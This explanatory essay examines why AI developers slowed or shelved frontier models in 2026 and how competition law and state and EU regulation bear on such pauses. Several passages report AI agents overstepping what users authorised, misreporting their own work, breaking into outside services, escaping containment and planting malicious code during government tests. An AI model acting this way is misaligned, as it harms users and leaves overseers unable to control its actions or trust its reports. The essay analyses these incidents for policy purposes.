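OpenAI gave up a planned product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at finishing complex tasks but more likely to exceed what the user had authorised and less reliable in describing what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had been trying to make the model more persistent, which customers want, but found it hard to do so without also making it overstep. The decision probably cost less than withholding a flagship would have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Customers also have reasons to avoid an agent that misreports its work.

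### Before or after harm?

OpenAI first paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. Anthropic's August pause also followed break-ins. The September pause followed a containment failure that OpenAI considered less serious than earlier incidents. The Astra slowdown, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay all came before those models were known to have harmed anyone.

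No regulator or court is known to have required any of these decisions, but OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required the company to slow work on Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The early decisions are better evidence of self-restraint than the late ones, because after a public attack a board that cares only about profit might well approve a pause to reassure customers and head off regulation. That explanation works less well for Anthropic's November delay, although the company was selling shares that month and a reputation for caution may have helped the sale. None of the training pauses is known to have lasted the three months that the safety work takes in the earlier example.

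### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would extend the coordination internationally, including to authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but the other two steps need cooperation.

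Employees had made a similar argument in July in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The first 1,134 signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. This required little of them, because asking for the means to slow down later doesn't commit anyone to slow down now.

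Anthropic raised a commercial version of the same concern with investors, warning in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less careful competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which quotes this warning, adds that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. A three-month delay is long when most revenue comes from such new models.

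Two imaginary companies can each release a model now or spend three more months making it safer. If only one releases now, it takes $2 billion in sales from the other. Each early release also creates a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost both companies $50 billion. The company responsible would pay damages, while the other would face public anger and new regulation. Anthropic's prospectus warns of this kind of shared loss, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

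Each early release therefore costs each company an expected $500 million. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, relative to both companies waiting.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −2.5; B: +1.5 |
| A releases now | A: +1.5; B: −2.5 | A: −1; B: −1 |

A is $1.5 billion better off if it releases now, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Society does even worse, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the two companies.

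The result depends on how many customers would switch. If an early release won only $400 million in sales, it would not cover its expected cost of $500 million, and each company would wait even without an agreement. Companies also face this choice repeatedly, so if each could check whether the other had waited, it could promise to wait next time only if the other waited now. Evaluators inside both companies could make these checks possible.

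OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, so the claim that a company can't afford to is too strong when the delay is only a few weeks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. Within weeks, the company announced a six-week delay. The claim is more plausible for a delay of six months or a year, which neither company has tried.

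Competition can also spread good practices. In his November sequel, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice afterward. This can work for a whistleblower policy or better testing, but a long delay may drive away the same staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by building ever more powerful models, encourages others to race.

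Other critics distrust the plan to slow the industry because it comes from one of the industry's leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the race more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect rich incumbents because newcomers could not afford to comply with strict rules. Legislators can partly address this objection by exempting small developers, but an agreement among the leading companies would be harder to defend.

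### An agreement to slow down may be illegal

If both companies in the example agreed to wait, each would avoid the $1 billion loss. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so competitors can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

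A promise by two developers to hold back their best models looks like a limit on output, because customers would have to wait and could not turn to the other company. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that competition law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had proposed considering. Joint safety tests and shared research are easier to defend, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

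Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress based the Sherman Act on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and only Congress can make an exception. Two AI developers who argued that competition itself made their products unsafe would face the same objection.

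But competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition between them. A joint letter to Washington is therefore much safer legally than a private agreement to slow down. Each company may also decide independently to wait.

An article in Lawfare proposes legal protection for responsible cooperation on safety. It suggests that even without a new law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies share research, but it would not clearly cover a pause, and customers could still sue. A law that required every developer to pause would make an agreement between them unnecessary.

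### How a company's own rules become enforceable

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. Condon quotes the president as saying the US would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

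California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of a company's own promises legally binding. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

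If a developer fails to follow its framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer weakens the framework beforehand, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Breaking a promise made only under the White House accord carries no such penalty.

The penalty is tiny compared with the $2 billion at stake in the example, but directors still may not knowingly break the law for profit.

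New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, which matter because an attorney general can't punish a breach that nobody outside the company has noticed.

The European Union (EU) relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. A company can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, but companies that refuse to sign the code have the same duty.

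Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. In the two-company example, a fine of that size, if it were certain, would reduce the advantage of releasing early from $1.5 billion to $500 million. The Commission can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost the company more than the fine.

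### Will companies promise less?

A company that faces a penalty for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose that without a penalty, a company promises three months of testing but keeps the promise half the time and otherwise does no testing. The public gets an average of six weeks. Under a penalty that makes the company always keep its word, the public is better off if the promise drops to two months but worse off if it drops to one.

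The clearest sign that this is happening is that OpenAI and Anthropic now have separate documents for legal compliance. Critics say Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its voluntary policy. The timing of other changes is less conclusive. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to competitors in April 2025, months before California passed its law. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, just after the law took effect, but the company blamed competition and a lack of effective regulation.

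Legal duties have probably strengthened at least one commitment, because OpenAI's compliance document covers harmful manipulation, as the European code does. A minimum standard stops companies from escaping a duty by promising less. California requires a framework to cover certain subjects but mostly lets the company decide how much protection to offer. An auditor can check whether the company kept a weak promise but can't require a stronger one unless the law sets a standard.

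### Company expertise and outside authority

Developers know their own systems far better than legislators do. OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company's monitoring caught the agent that reached the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. At that pace, a detailed statute could easily go out of date before it took effect. Companies, by contrast, can change a test the day they find a flaw in it.

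Yet a company can be wrong about its own model, or test it too narrowly. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test of whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would plant malicious code in software that others rely on, Astra did so without authorisation more often than Sol (29.2% against 6.3% with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off), according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The tests differed, so both results can be right, but customers who read only OpenAI's account would have had too favourable a picture of Astra.

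Outside evaluators need independence as well as access. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate the company, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset its client. The magazine also doubts METR's independence because of a funder's personal ties to Anthropic, but METR publicly disagreed with the company's risk report shortly before the share listing. A regulator could reduce these conflicts of interest by choosing the auditor, or by barring a company from dismissing an auditor that reports a problem.

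The best case for regulators is that they can make every developer wait. In the two-company example, A already knows that waiting would be better for both companies, so more expertise would not change its decision. It needs to know that B will wait too. Government can also decide when a pause ends, rather than leaving that decision to a company that loses money every week the pause lasts. Regulators may still be too cautious, understaffed or open to political pressure, which is a reason to let companies design the tests and have officials check them.

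Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. By August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. In November, Amodei set out five elements he thinks any AI law should contain, and he opposed broad preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption could remove the duties California, New York and Illinois have created, even if Congress put nothing comparable in their place.
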